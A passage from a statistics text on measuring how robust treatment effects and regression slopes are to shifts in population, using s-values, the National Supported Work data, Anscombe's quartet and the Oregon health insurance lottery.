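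| Analysis | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Original | 100 to 600 |
| Different covariates | −40 to 200 |
| Different estimator | 80 to 500 |
| Both changed | −300 to −30 |

One change is enough for a claim to lose support, and two reverse it. In simulations with a weak true effect, Dang and colleagues found that in 81.5% of data sets, none of the 16 possible analyses gave an interval containing zero, yet at least one gave a significant effect in the wrong direction. Counting only intervals that contain zero would have made these claims look perfectly robust.

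The counts depend on which alternatives the analyst lists, and listing more can lower the counts but never raise them. Dang and colleagues compared participants in a US job-training programme with people from a national survey. Their baseline analysis estimated that the programme lowered earnings by $3,807. Adding more covariates changed this to a gain of $879, but the interval contained zero. A significant gain took three changes. When they allowed a few more options for each decision, a single change produced a significant gain of $1,205.

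A low count also doesn't necessarily indicate fragility, since the changed analysis may be better. If the additional covariates remove bias, the original claim of a loss was wrong. In another analysis, which used data from the randomized experiment itself, switching to a matching estimator removed support for a gain. Dang and colleagues found that this happened because the estimator always picked the first of several equally good matches. Averaging over all of them restored support for the gain.

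### Reporting stability separately

A claim can also survive every listed change of analysis and still depend on a few records. Hait (2026), in *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability*, therefore proposes reporting stability separately from evidence and calibration instead of averaging it into an overall score. Evidence measures how far the test statistic lies beyond its critical value. Calibration concerns whether the study's design had acceptable error rates and enough power for an effect size fixed in advance. Stability is the smallest disturbance, within a class the analyst declares, that makes the claim fail. In the strict version, a result must pass on all three, so strong evidence cannot make up for poor stability.

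Hait applies this to data that William Gosset, writing as "Student", used when he developed the t-test. Ten patients took two sleeping drugs, and on average they slept 1.58 hours longer with the second. The t-statistic is 4.06 and the critical value 1.83, so the evidence is 2.23. Calibration has no score, because nobody recorded a target effect or power in advance. To measure stability, Hait counts a bias of 0.25 hours, or a 10% increase in the standard error, as one unit of disturbance. The result becomes non-significant at 3.33 units. If one unit of bias is 0.5 hours, that falls to 1.72, so readers need to know the units to interpret the number.

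The s-value does not require such units, but it covers only reweightings of the ten patients. Nine of them slept longer with the second drug and one slept equally long with both. The mean reaches zero only if that one patient receives all the weight, so the estimated s-value is 0.1. No reweighting can make the mean negative. A constant bias of more than 1.58 hours would reverse the sign because it changes the measurements rather than their weights.

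## A job-training experiment: letting some factors shift while others stay fixed

The unrestricted s-value allows marginal and conditional shifts at once. An analyst who expects only one kind of shift in the next population needs an s-value that permits only that kind.

### Changing the mix of groups

Let E stand for the factors that may shift, and write m(e) for the mean of Z among people with E = e. Under a marginal shift each m(e) stays the same, so the new mean of Z is just the average of m(E) over the new mix of groups. The KL divergence of the whole distribution also equals the divergence of the mix alone. The task is therefore to find the closest mix at which m(E) has mean zero. The exponential tilt solves it, with m(E) in place of Z:

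s_E = inf over λ of E[exp(λm(E))] = inf over λ of E[exp(λE[Z | E])].

Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove this formula and give the closest distribution, which weights everyone in group e in proportion to exp(λm(e)).

Jensen's inequality shows how s_E relates to s. The exponential function is convex, so within each group the average of exp(λZ) is at least exp(λm(e)). Averaging over the groups gives

E[exp(λm(E))] ≤ E[exp(λZ)]

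for every λ, and so s_E ≤ s. The same argument applies when the analyst adds a variable to E. The mean effect at each age is an average of the mean effects at each combination of age and education, so the s-value for age can't exceed the s-value for age and education together. With no factors in E, a nonzero mean has s_E = 0. Each new factor can only raise it, up to s itself once the factors determine Z completely.

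This makes directional s-values hard to compare between studies. A team that recorded only age may report a lower s_E than a team that recorded age and education, even if both studied the same people.

If m(e) is positive in every group, s_E is 0, even if many individuals lose. A programme could harm 40% of people at every age and still have s_E = 0 for age, as long as the other 60% gain enough to keep the average effect at each age positive.

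In slides for a 2023 talk, Gupta and Rothenhäusler call s_E the "conditional" s-value, because it holds the distribution given E fixed, and they call the unrestricted s-value "marginal". For an average treatment effect with the covariates as E, −log s_E equals the quantity that the economist Pietro Spini calls δ*.

### Changing the responses within groups

Gupta and Rothenhäusler define directional s-values only for marginal shifts. The formula for the opposite case, where the mix of groups stays fixed and the responses change, is our own derivation from the same inequality. (A predictive model faces this kind of shift when it moves between hospitals that treat similar patients differently.)

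Let M_e(λ) = E[exp(λZ) | E = e] be the moment generating function within group e. The argument for a mean applies inside each group, so the divergence within group e is at least

λ × (new mean of Z in group e) − log M_e(λ).

Now average this over the groups, using their original shares. The within-group divergences average to the total KL divergence. The new means average to zero, because that is the condition the shift has to meet. What remains is that the KL divergence is at least −E[log M_E(λ)], for every λ. Tilting all the groups by the same λ, chosen so that the overall mean is zero, turns this into an equality. The s-value for conditional shifts is therefore

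inf over λ of exp(E[log E(exp(λZ) | E)]).

This formula takes the geometric mean of the groups' moment generating functions, whereas the unrestricted s-value takes their ordinary average. The geometric mean is never larger, so the conditional-shift value cannot exceed s either. Adding variables to E can only lower this value, the opposite of the effect on s_E, because holding the shares of more groups fixed leaves fewer shifts to choose from.

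### Two worked examples

Suppose Z is E plus independent noise, where E is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ². The formulas then have closed forms. The last two columns use μ = 1, τ = 1 and σ = 2.

| What may shift | Smallest KL divergence | Example | exp(−KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only E | μ²/(2τ²) | 0.500 | 0.607 |
| Only the noise | μ²/(2σ²) | 0.125 | 0.882 |
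| Both | μ²/(2(τ² + σ²)) | 0.100 | 0.905 |

The noise has a larger variance than E, so changing its mean by a given amount is a smaller shift. When both can shift, the closest distribution splits the required fall of 1 in proportion to the variances, lowering the mean of E by 0.2 and the mean of the noise by 0.8. If most of the noise is measurement error, only the first row is very informative about people.

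Now suppose two equally large groups have mean gains of +3 and −1, and individual gains vary around each mean with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is again 1.

| What may shift | s-value | Closest distribution with mean zero |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group shares | 0.877 | 25% in the first group, means +3 and −1 |
| Only the responses | 0.607 | 50% in the first group, means +2 and −2 |
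| Both | 0.903 | 30% in the first group, means about +2.8 and −1.2 |

This result is fragile mainly because the two groups differ so much, which the unrestricted value of 0.903 does not show on its own. The two restricted values suggest that learning the group shares in the next population is more useful than studying how responses might change.

### The National Supported Work data

From 1975 to 1979, the National Supported Work programme gave subsidised jobs to former offenders, former drug addicts, women on welfare and high-school dropouts at fifteen sites in the United States. According to *Doubly weighted M-estimation for nonrandom assignment and missing outcomes* (2020), ten of the sites randomly assigned eligible people to the programme or to a control group. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used the results to test whether methods without randomization could reproduce the experimental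 estimate, and his data have been a standard test case since. The programme's evaluators found that it raised women's earnings substantially and men's by less, as *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) recounts. A different mix of men and women would therefore have changed the average effect.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler analyse data on 722 men, 297 of whom joined the programme. The outcome is earnings in 1978. The covariates are age, years of education, indicators for being Black and for being Hispanic, marital status, lack of a high school degree, and earnings in 1975.

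Nobody's individual effect Z is visible in these data, because each man either joined the programme or did not. But s_E requires only the average effect within each group, and random assignment makes that average estimable. It is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the mean earnings of participants with given covariates minus the mean earnings of controls with the same covariates. The estimate of the directional s-value is then

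inf over λ of (1/n) Σ exp(λ × estimated CATE of person i).

Gupta and Rothenhäusler estimate the effects with a causal forest, which averages many decision trees to estimate how an effect varies with covariates. The overall average effect is $820, with a standard error of $492 and a 95% interval from about −$144 to $1,784. Sampling error alone therefore leaves the sign in some doubt, even without a change in population.

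They then let one covariate shift at a time and plot the lowest and highest average effect within each KL divergence. A shift in age, education, either of the two race and ethnicity indicators, or 1975 earnings can reverse the sign, but a shift in marital status or in the share without a degree cannot. The estimated effect is positive for both married and unmarried men, so changing the share who are married can't make the average negative.

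The average effect is most sensitive to age, education and 1975 earnings, but this result calls for some caution because they are also the only three covariates with more than two values. Dividing 722 men by age produces small groups, and chance will make some of their estimated effects too high and others too low. By the earlier Jensen argument, this extra spread raises the estimated s_E. A method that smooths too heavily errs in the opposite direction, because it pulls the group effects together and may hide a group with a negative effect. Gupta and Rothenhäusler add an estimator in the 2023 version of their paper that corrects for such bias in large samples, but 722 men with highly variable earnings are not a large sample for this purpose.

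Sensitivity to age may also reflect other covariates that vary with age, rather than age itself. The distribution of these covariates given age stays fixed, so when the share of older men rises, characteristics that are more common among older men also become more common overall.

### Opposite signs in two parts of the sample

The same data contain an actual reversal. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba selected a subset of LaLonde's men for whom 1974 earnings data were available. Gupta and Rothenhäusler estimate the average effect separately for this subset and for the remaining men.

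| | Dehejia-Wahba subset | Remaining men |
|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 445 | 277 |
| Average effect on 1978 earnings | $1,637 | −$848 |
| Standard error | $669 | $657 |
| 95% interval | $326 to $2,948 | −$2,136 to $441 |
| Mean age of participants | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Mean 1975 earnings of participants | $1,532 | $5,600 |

The interval for the remaining men includes zero, so the data do not establish that the programme harmed them. The evidence that the two effects differ is stronger, since the gap of $2,484 is 2.6 times its standard error of about $938. The men who seem to have gained were older and had earned much less in 1975 than the others, which matches the directions the s-values indicated. Plausibly, the programme helped men with few other prospects, while those who already earned more gave up better jobs to join it, but the data are too limited to confirm this.

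*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* notes that the Dehejia-Wahba subset is the most commonly used version of the data. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) reports results for the full sample, the Dehejia-Wahba subset and a third, smaller group from an early phase of the experiment, as Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd did in 2005. The effect reported for the LaLonde data can therefore be $820 or twice that, depending on which men an author kept.

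### Carrying an estimate to a new population

If shifts in a few factors can reverse a sign, knowing those factors in a new population should help predict the effect there. Gupta and Rothenhäusler give the example of a job programme that someone has tested in New York and wants to bring to Boston. The age of job seekers in Boston may be available from existing surveys, but other covariates would be expensive to collect. Of these, the ones most worth collecting are those with s_E closest to 1.

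Suppose the analyst learns only Boston's average age. Infinitely many reweightings of the New York participants have that average, and they give different effects. The 2021 version of the method uses the reweighting closest to the New York data in KL divergence. This is another exponential tilt, with weights proportional to exp(λ × age). The analyst then computes the average effect with those weights. If the analyst knows several averages, each factor gets its own λ.

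For example, suppose the New York participants are 20, 30 and 40 years old in equal numbers, and the average age in Boston is 33. After the tilt, the three age groups make up 19.5%, 31% and 49.5% of the total. The table shows two possible patterns of effects, each averaging $200 in New York.

| Effect at 20, 30 and 40 | Estimate for Boston | True effect if Boston has 35% aged 20 and 65% aged 40 | True effect if Boston has 70% aged 30 and 30% aged 40 |
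|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000, $200, −$600 | −$40 | −$40 | −$40 |
| $1,000, −$400, $0 | $71 | $350 | −$280 |

When the effect changes with age in a straight line, the average age is enough. Otherwise the estimate can have the wrong sign. Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove that, under a marginal shift in the matched factors, the error is at most twice the largest gap between the group effects and the best-fitting straight line. In the second row that gap is $450, so the error is at most $900, a bound of little use for an effect of this size. Their 2023 version matches the whole distribution of the chosen factors instead of the averages, which removes the problem with curved effects but requires more data from Boston.

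They tested the 2021 procedure on the National Supported Work data by treating the two subsets as two populations. The training data consisted of the 277 men outside the Dehejia-Wahba subset plus a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of that subset, and the rest of the subset was the target. The added men ensured that the training data included some people like those in the target. Matching the averages of age, education and 1975 earnings brought the estimate closer to the target's average effect.

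This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Gupta and Rothenhäusler had found the three sensitive factors by analysing all 722 men, including those who later served as the target, whose outcomes would be unknown in a real transfer. The "true" effect in the target is also an estimate, with a standard error of more than $600. The experiment covers only one pair of populations, and redrawing the added men does not change that.

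The other test uses chemical measurements and quality scores for 1,599 red and 4,898 white wines. The parameters are the pH and density coefficients from a regression of quality on eleven chemical properties. The training data were all the red wines plus 1%, 5% or 10% of the white wines, and the remaining white wines were the target. According to the directional s-values, both coefficients were sensitive to alcohol and sulphates, among other properties. Matching the averages of the sensitive properties reduced the error in almost every case.

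The exception was the density coefficient, whose estimate improved little when the training data included only 1% of the white wines, or about 49 bottles. To match the averages of white wine, the tilt must put heavy weight on those bottles or on red wines that resemble white ones. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest that the target was partly outside the range of the training data.

The method also has a version for predictive models. It looks for the closest reweighting of the red wines that yields a model with low error on a small sample of white wines (5% of those available), instead of one that matches averages. The resulting model predicted the quality of the other white wines much better than a model trained on the unweighted red wines. Because this version uses quality scores from the white wines, it can correct for more than a change in covariates.

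### What a trial cannot reveal about individual effects

Matching covariates doesn't help if people with the same covariates respond differently in the new population. The conditional-shift formula from earlier in this section can't measure that risk, because it requires the distribution of individual effects within each group, which no experiment reveals.

Suppose 60% of a programme's participants have a job a year later, compared with 50% of the control group, so the average effect is a gain of 10 percentage points. The programme may have found jobs for 10% of people and caused nobody to lose one, or it may have found jobs for 50% and left another 40% without jobs they would otherwise have had. Both possibilities fit the data, because nobody can be in the programme and the control group at once.

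| Gained a job | Lost a job | Unaffected | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.900 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.994 |

In the first case, no reweighting of these people can make the average effect negative, but in the second, a tiny shift is enough. We could not determine which case is true by adding more participants.

Another obstacle is that researchers who want to apply a trial's results elsewhere often have covariates from the target population but no outcomes. Their data can't be used to estimate how outcomes differ between the trial and the target among people with the same covariates. Outcomes can differ because clinics deliver a treatment less carefully than the trial did, or because a person's outcome depends on how many neighbours also received it. The most familiar cause is an unmeasured characteristic that changes the treatment's effect. In *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity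 Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026), Asiaee, Pal and Huling write the resulting error as the product of how strongly the characteristic changes the effect and how much more common it is in the target. If carriers of a gene benefit from a blood pressure drug by 4 points less than other people, and they make up 15% of the trial but 25% of the target, the trial overstates the average benefit in the target by 0.4 points.

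Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, work with each arm of the trial separately to avoid individual effects. The trial shows the distribution of outcomes among treated people and among controls. They assume that, for people with given covariates in a given arm, each outcome is between 1/Λ and Λ times as common in the target as in the trial. With Λ = 1, outcomes do not shift. With Λ = 2, each outcome can be between half and twice as common in the target.

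For any Λ, they then find the lowest possible mean in the treated arm by making the lowest outcomes as common as the limit permits and all others as rare as it permits. With Λ = 2, this doubles the weight of the lowest third of outcomes and halves the weight of the rest. They find the highest possible mean in the control arm the same way, but give the extra weight to the highest outcomes. Subtracting this control mean from the treated mean gives the lowest average effect consistent with Λ. The calculation requires little more than sorting the outcomes.

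The tipping point, Λ*, is the smallest Λ at which the range of possible effects includes zero. In the jobs example it is √1.25, or about 1.12. Joblessness would have to rise by 12% among treated people, from 40% to 44.7%, and fall by 11% among controls, from 50% to the same 44.7%. These changes are small, but they require outcomes to get worse with the programme and better without it. A recession would raise joblessness in both arms and might leave the difference between them almost unchanged. Because the method lets the arms shift independently, Λ* can understate how robust a finding is to the changes people expect.

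Λ restricts the density ratio at every outcome, whereas under a limit on KL divergence a rare outcome can become many times more common. Asiaee and colleagues mention a KL limit as a possible extension. It would usually give wider ranges.

In one set of simulations, with 500 people in the trial and 1,000 in the target, the range for Λ = 1 almost never contained the true effect. The range for Λ = 1.4 contained it 98% of the time. The range for Λ = 2 always contained it and was 2.8 units wide, while a range that assumed only a minimum and maximum possible outcome was 14.6 units wide. Asiaee and colleagues also enlarged the trial from 200 to 5,000 people while ignoring the outcome shift. The share of ordinary confidence intervals that contained the true effect fell from about 50% to under 10%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

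These were all simulations with shifts that the researchers built in. Asiaee and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a real trial, and they give no confidence intervals for the bounds. If outcomes have no natural maximum, one very high earner can dominate the upper bound, so they trim extreme values in their simulations. They suggest judging a plausible Λ by comparing outcomes between groups the trial recorded, such as younger and older participants in the same arm, but they warn that these estimates are noisy in the tails.

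### Why a uniform sample looks robust

Suppose the first city's job-training study had enrolled only people under 40, who each gain $1,000. Its s-value would be 0 instead of 0.92. But the actual study is more informative because it shows that older people lose money.

This happens with any measure based on reweighting. In the normal example, s_E is exp(−μ²/2τ²), so recruiting people with similar effects reduces τ, which lowers s_E and makes the result look sturdier. In *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, Melody Huang (2024) describes this as a paradox in earlier work on robustness, including Huang's own and a measure by Martin Devaux and Naoki Egami that the R package *exr* computes. It is paradoxical because one would expect a uniform sample to be harder to generalize from.

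Huang's answer is that a uniform sample gives a robust estimate for a narrower population. Generalizing from a trial requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target had some chance of being in the trial. If a share p of the target lacks any counterpart in the trial, then the error is

p × (average effect among people like those in the trial − average effect among the missing people).

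In the second city, 70% of participants are 40 or over. A study of younger people alone would predict a gain of $1,000 there, but the true result is a loss of $400. The error would be 0.7 × ($1,000 + $1,000) = $1,400.

Huang also expresses the error through R², the share of the variation in individual effects across the target that depends on whether a person belongs to a group missing from the trial. The total variation depends on the treatment and the target population, so the researcher can't reduce it by recruiting differently. If the trial captures less of it, more must come from the people the trial left out. In the example, effects do not vary at all among the younger participants, yet R² is 1, so uniform effects in a trial are reassuring only if effects are also uniform in the target.

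To summarize how much missing overlap a result can withstand, Huang sets p equal to R² and finds the value at which the average effect in the target would be zero. With the same amount of variation among missing and included people, this overlap robustness value is

a/(1 + a), where a is the estimated effect divided by the standard deviation of individual effects.

The standard deviation of individual effects is unknown for the reason the jobs example illustrates, but the outcomes in the two arms give an upper limit for it. In that example, the variance could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.89. Using the upper limit makes the robustness value cautious.

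Huang applies this to a trial in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to groups of young adults, averaging about $7,500 per group. Applicants had to write a proposal and pass a screening, so the trial may have excluded everyone without a certain level of initiative or connections. The grants increased vocational training by 337 hours on average. Reweighting the trial to match the rest of northern Uganda on age, gender, education and assets lowers the estimate to 207 hours, with a robustness value of 0.37. The estimate would fall to zero if 37% of the target population were of a kind missing from the trial and that difference explained 37% of the variation in effects. The effect on cash earnings has a robustness value of only 0.18. Its reweighted estimate is 7,220 Ugandan shillings with a standard error of 7,140, so its sign is uncertain even with perfect overlap.

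The robustness value alone does not avoid the paradox. It rises with the ratio a, which is higher in a more uniform sample. This is the same signal-to-noise ratio that determines the s-value of a normal distribution, where Huang's two results would correspond to s-values of about 0.84 and 0.98. If the individual effects were known, the robustness value for the study of people under 40 would reach its maximum of 1, even though the sign reverses in the second city. To avoid being misled, the analyst has to judge separately how many people are missing and how different they might be. Huang suggests basing this judgement on groups that the trial did include, by calculating how far off the estimate would have been without them.

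## Anscombe's quartet: regression slopes with equal p-values and unequal stability

The s-value of a regression slope is harder to compute than that of an average treatment effect. An average treatment effect is a mean, so a single exponential tilt is enough to find its s-value, but a slope is not the mean of any quantity that a study records for each person. Anscombe's quartet, a group of four tiny data sets from 1973, shows how the calculation works and where it can fail.

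The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed the four datasets to persuade his colleagues to plot their data. Each has eleven points, and in each the average of x is 9, the average of y is 7.50, the correlation is 0.816 and the least-squares line is y = 3.00 + 0.50x. But their plots look very different. In set 1, the points are scattered around a rising line. Set 2 follows a smooth curve that rises until x = 11 and then falls. Set 3 lies on a line with a slope of about 0.35, except for one point far above it. In set 4, ten points have x = 8 and the eleventh has x = 19.

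Gupta and Rothenhäusler computed two s-values for each slope. The first, s, allows any reweighting, and s_X allows only a marginal shift in x.

| Data set | Slope | p-value | s | s_X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.00217 | 0 | 0 |

According to the table, set 2 has the most fragile slope, and no reweighting can reverse the slopes of sets 3 and 4. For set 3, however, reweighting the eleven points themselves can reverse the slope.

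### The formula for a fitted line

Least squares chooses the intercept a and the slope b that minimize the average of (y − a − bx)². At the minimum, the residuals y − a − bx average to zero, and so do the residuals multiplied by x. Statisticians call such conditions estimating equations. For a flat line at height a, they become

E[y − a] = 0 and E[x(y − a)] = 0.

Both conditions say that some mean is zero, so the exponential tilt still works, with one λ for each:

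s(a) = inf over λ₁, λ₂ of E[exp((λ₁ + λ₂x)(y − a))].

Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove a general version for parameters that minimize the average of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Let ℓ(η, D) be the derivative of the loss for record D when the whole parameter vector equals η. The s-value for reaching η is then

inf over λ of E[exp(λᵀℓ(η, D))],

where λ has one component for each parameter. In logistic regression, for instance, the outcome minus its predicted probability takes the place of the residual. The function is still convex in λ, however many parameters there are. For a directional s-value, the analyst first averages ℓ within each group, as with a mean.

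If x and y are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the s-value of the slope works out to

s = √(1 − ρ²).

The closest distribution with a zero slope keeps the averages of both variables and multiplies their variances by 1 − ρ². Anscombe's correlation would give an s-value of 0.58. A slope that explains 4% of the variance, which is common in social science, has an s-value of 0.98 however large the sample.

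### The free intercept

The formula for s(a) holds the flat line at a fixed height a, but the sign of the slope does not depend on the height. The s-value of the slope alone is therefore the largest s(a) over all heights a. In a regression with more covariates, it is the maximum over all values of the other coefficients.

This outer search is not convex, because a mixture of two distributions with zero slope can have a nonzero slope. Suppose income is unrelated to schooling within each of two towns, but both are higher on average in one town. The slope is zero in each town but positive when the towns are combined. Without convexity, the search can stop at a reweighting that is better than any nearby one, even though a much better one exists elsewhere.

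The algorithm of Gupta and Rothenhäusler is a local search of this kind. It minimizes

δ × slope + KL divergence

over the weights of the data points. At each step it replaces the slope with a linear approximation plus a penalty for moving far, which gives a simple formula for the new weights. Points that pull the slope up lose weight, and points that pull it down gain weight. The analyst then adjusts δ until the slope reaches zero. At the best reweighting, each point's weight is proportional to exp(λ × the derivative of the slope with respect to that weight), but inferior stopping points can satisfy the same condition.

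The exp(−KL) of any reweighting that the search finds with a slope of zero is a lower bound on s. A high value shows that the sign is fragile, but a low value may only mean that the search failed.

A method that needs less computation fixes all the other coefficients at their original estimates, which leaves a convex problem. This plug-in value is also a lower bound. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest it as a first check, because a large value establishes instability, although a small one does not establish stability. The bound is 0 for all four of Anscombe's data sets, so it does not show whether the slopes are stable. The intercept stays at 3.00 and every y is above 3.00, so no reweighting can make a flat line at that height the best fit. If x is measured from its average, the fixed intercept becomes 7.5, but the bounds for sets 1, 2 and 3 are still 0. This is because, in each of these sets,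 all points to the left of some x are below 7.5 and all points to the right are above it.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann use a different shortcut, which treats the slope as if it were a mean. For each point they add to the estimated slope the point's influence,

(x − average x) × residual / variance of x,

and then apply the formula for a mean to these eleven numbers. The search is convex, so it cannot get stuck, but it assumes that the slope changes linearly with the weights. That is accurate only for small shifts.

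They apply the directional version to national savings rates, with four explanatory variables that include the share of the population under 15. They estimate that the coefficient of the under-15 share stays at about −0.2 or lower if the distribution of disposable income shifts by a KL divergence of at most 0.5. Its s-value for shifts in income is therefore below exp(−0.5), or 0.61.

### Curvature and shifts in x

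In set 2, the slope is 0.88 for the points from x = 4 to x = 11 and −0.39 for those from x = 11 to x = 14. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) explains that a curved relationship makes the least-squares slope depend on the distribution of x. *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a regression parameter as well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the explanatory variables when the distribution of y at each x is held fixed.

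When the average of y at each x lies on a straight line, marginal shifts in x leave the slope unchanged, so a nonzero slope has s_X = 0. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann conclude that s_X "captures whether the model is well-specified", but inferring a straight line from s_X = 0 requires a stronger condition. It is enough that no marginal shift in x can change the fitted line. If nearly all the weight moves close to two values of x, the line passes through the average of y at both. Since the same line must do this for every pair, all the averages lie on it.

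If s_X = 0, no shift in the marginal distribution of x can make the slope zero, but a shift may still change the slope. For example, if y = x² and x lies between 1 and 10, then s_X = 0 because a curve that always rises has a positive slope under every distribution of x. The proof in Gupta and Rothenhäusler therefore assumes that no marginal shift can change the coefficients at all.

The range of the data also matters. In set 2, the curve turns down just beyond x = 11. If the data had ended at x = 11, every reweighting would have had a positive slope, and s_X would have been 0.

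A well-specified line can also be unstable when something other than x shifts. Suppose each extra unit of a drug raises a health score by 2 points in patients with a certain gene variant and lowers it by 1 point in everyone else. Half the patients have the variant, and both groups receive the same range of doses. The average score rises by exactly 0.5 per unit, so a straight line fits it perfectly and s_X = 0. But if the share with the variant falls to a third, the slope is zero. The directional s-value for the gene is 0.945, so the sign is very fragile. Gupta and Rothenhäusler mention such varying effects as a source of instability, along with omitted covariates correlated with both x and y.

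### Checking the published values

With only eleven points, much of the table is easy to check. If k of the points share all the weight equally, the KL divergence is log(11/k), so exp(−KL) is k/11. Since the slope changes continuously with the weights, exp(−KL) for any reweighting with a zero or negative slope is a lower bound on s.

In set 2, equal weights on the seven points from x = 8 to x = 14 give a slope of −0.007, so the s-value is at least 7/11, or 0.636, slightly above the published 0.63. Unequal weights raise this bound to about 0.69. A similar search in set 1 gives at least 0.54, compared with the published 0.465. The ranking does not change, and the published values are lower in both sets, as one would expect from a method that produces lower bounds.

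The difference in set 3 is more serious. The outlier is at (13, 12.74), and the point to its right is at (14, 8.84). With half the weight on each, the slope is 8.84 − 12.74 = −3.9, so s is at least 2/11, or 0.18. The weights can also extend a little further to the left:

| Point in set 3 | Weight |
|---|---|
| (11, 7.81) | 5% |
| (12, 8.15) | 12% |
| (13, 12.74) | 37% |
| (14, 8.84) | 46% |

The slope is still negative, and the bound rises to 0.28. A finer search gives about 0.30.

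The published s-value of 0 probably reflects the local search. When all points have equal weights, the outlier pulls the slope up, so the algorithm reduces its weight. Once the outlier is gone, the other ten points lie almost exactly on a line with slope 0.35, and reweighting them hardly changes the slope, so the search gets stuck well above zero. To reach a negative slope, it would have to keep the outlier and move the remaining weight towards x = 14. The resulting population is strange, with 83% of the weight on two neighbouring points, and most analysts would worry more about whether the outlier is a recording error. Still, the sign can reverse, which an s-value of 0 would rule out.

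In set 4, whenever both values of x have some weight, the slope is

(12.50 − average y at x = 8) / 11.

The values of y at x = 8 run from 5.25 to 8.84, so every reweighting with a defined slope gives a slope between 0.33 and 0.66, and the s-value over these reweightings is 0. But the slope depends entirely on the point at x = 19. If a reweighting drops that point, all remaining points have the same x, and infinitely many lines fit equally well, including a flat one. The estimating equations then hold for a slope of zero, and applying the formula mechanically gives s = 10/11, or 0.91.

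The s-value of set 4 can be 0 or 0.91, depending on whether an undefined slope counts as zero. This may explain an inconsistency in the 2023 slides by Gupta and Rothenhäusler, where one caption describes set 4 as unstable under general shifts but a later table gives it s = 0. Their theorem requires a strictly convex loss, which guarantees a unique best fit, but the least squares loss is not strictly convex when x never varies.

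| Data set | Published s | First-order shortcut | Search on the eleven points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.40 | at least 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.54 | at least 0.69 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.21 | at least 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.91 if an undefined slope counts as zero) |

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann's shortcut gives values that are too low for the first three sets, but it does detect that the sign in set 3 can reverse.

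In sets 1, 2 and 3, each x occurs only once, so reweighting the values of x is the same as reweighting the points, and s and s_X must be equal when calculated exactly on the eleven points. They are equal in the published row for set 2, but in set 1 s is 0.465 and s_X is 0. The zero presumably comes from a smoothed estimate of the average y at each x, which treats the scatter around the line as noise. Smoothing is reasonable because one point is a poor estimate of an average, but it makes s_X depend on the smoothing method as well as the data.

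### P-values, specification tests and leverage

The p-value is the same for all four data sets, so it cannot distinguish the curve in set 2 from the cloud in set 1. Specification tests can, and the best known is Ramsey's RESET test, which adds powers of the fitted values to the regression and checks whether they improve the fit. It would easily detect the curve in set 2. But Gupta and Rothenhäusler point out that such tests do not measure how much the distribution would have to shift to change the result. With enough data, RESET would reject a straight line for y = x² even though no shift within the range of x would reverse the slope's sign. It would not flag the drug example, where a modest change in the patient mix removes the effect. The s-value distinguishes these cases, provided the analyst recorded the gene.

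Buja and colleagues propose a diagnostic for individual coefficients that compares the usual standard error with one that remains valid if the model is wrong. In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, switching to the second standard error reduces the t-statistic for the percentage of industrial use from 2.82 to 1.53, but moves the one for median income further from zero, from −0.98 to −1.70. The diagnostic concerns sampling error within the same population, so a coefficient can pass it even if its sign could easily reverse in another population. The two problems are connected, though, because a slope that depends on the distribution of x also varies between random samples with different values of x, even when y has no noise.

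Leverage measures how far a point's x is from the average, without using y. Sets 1, 2 and 3 have the same x values, so their leverages are identical and cannot reveal the curve in set 2 or the outlier in set 3. In set 4, the point at x = 19 has a leverage of 1, the highest possible value, so the fitted line must pass through it whatever its y. If that y had been 5 instead of 12.50, the slope would have been negative. The s-value does not account for this possibility, because its calculation only reweights the points. A published s-value of 0 for a slope is therefore much more convincing alongside a scatter plot and a list of leverages.

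## The Oregon health insurance experiment: comparing the measure with real populations

The KL divergence that reverses a sign is hard to judge without knowing how far apart real populations are. Oregon's lottery for public health insurance allows a comparison, because census data describe the people in every other state who would have qualified for the same insurance.

### The lottery

In 2008 Oregon had enough money to add about 10,000 adults to one part of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. To qualify, people had to be aged 19 to 64, have gone without insurance for six months, and have an income below the federal poverty level and assets below $2,000. The state put 89,824 people on a waiting list and selected 35,169 of them by lottery. Winners gained only the right to apply, and about 60% of them did. The state turned down about half of these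 applications, mostly because the applicants earned too much, so about 30% of the winners enrolled.

Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012), in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, surveyed lottery winners and non-winners about a year later and received 23,741 usable responses. Among non-winners, 55.5% had paid out of pocket for medical care in the previous six months. Winning lowered this share by 5.8 percentage points. It also raised the share with an outpatient visit by 6.2 points, from 57.4%, but had no clear effect on emergency room visits. These are the effects of being offered insurance. The effects of having it are larger (a 20-point fall in the share who paid out of pocket) because most winners never enrolled.

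People in the experiment were older, less healthy and more often White than the national average. Spini (2021), in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, asks how different the recipients would have to be for the offer to lose its effect. The latest draft, from January 2026, divides people into 64 groups by six yes-or-no characteristics: whether they are White, female, over 50, educated beyond high school, urban residents, and smokers. Smoking is a proxy for health.

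### Defining and estimating δ*
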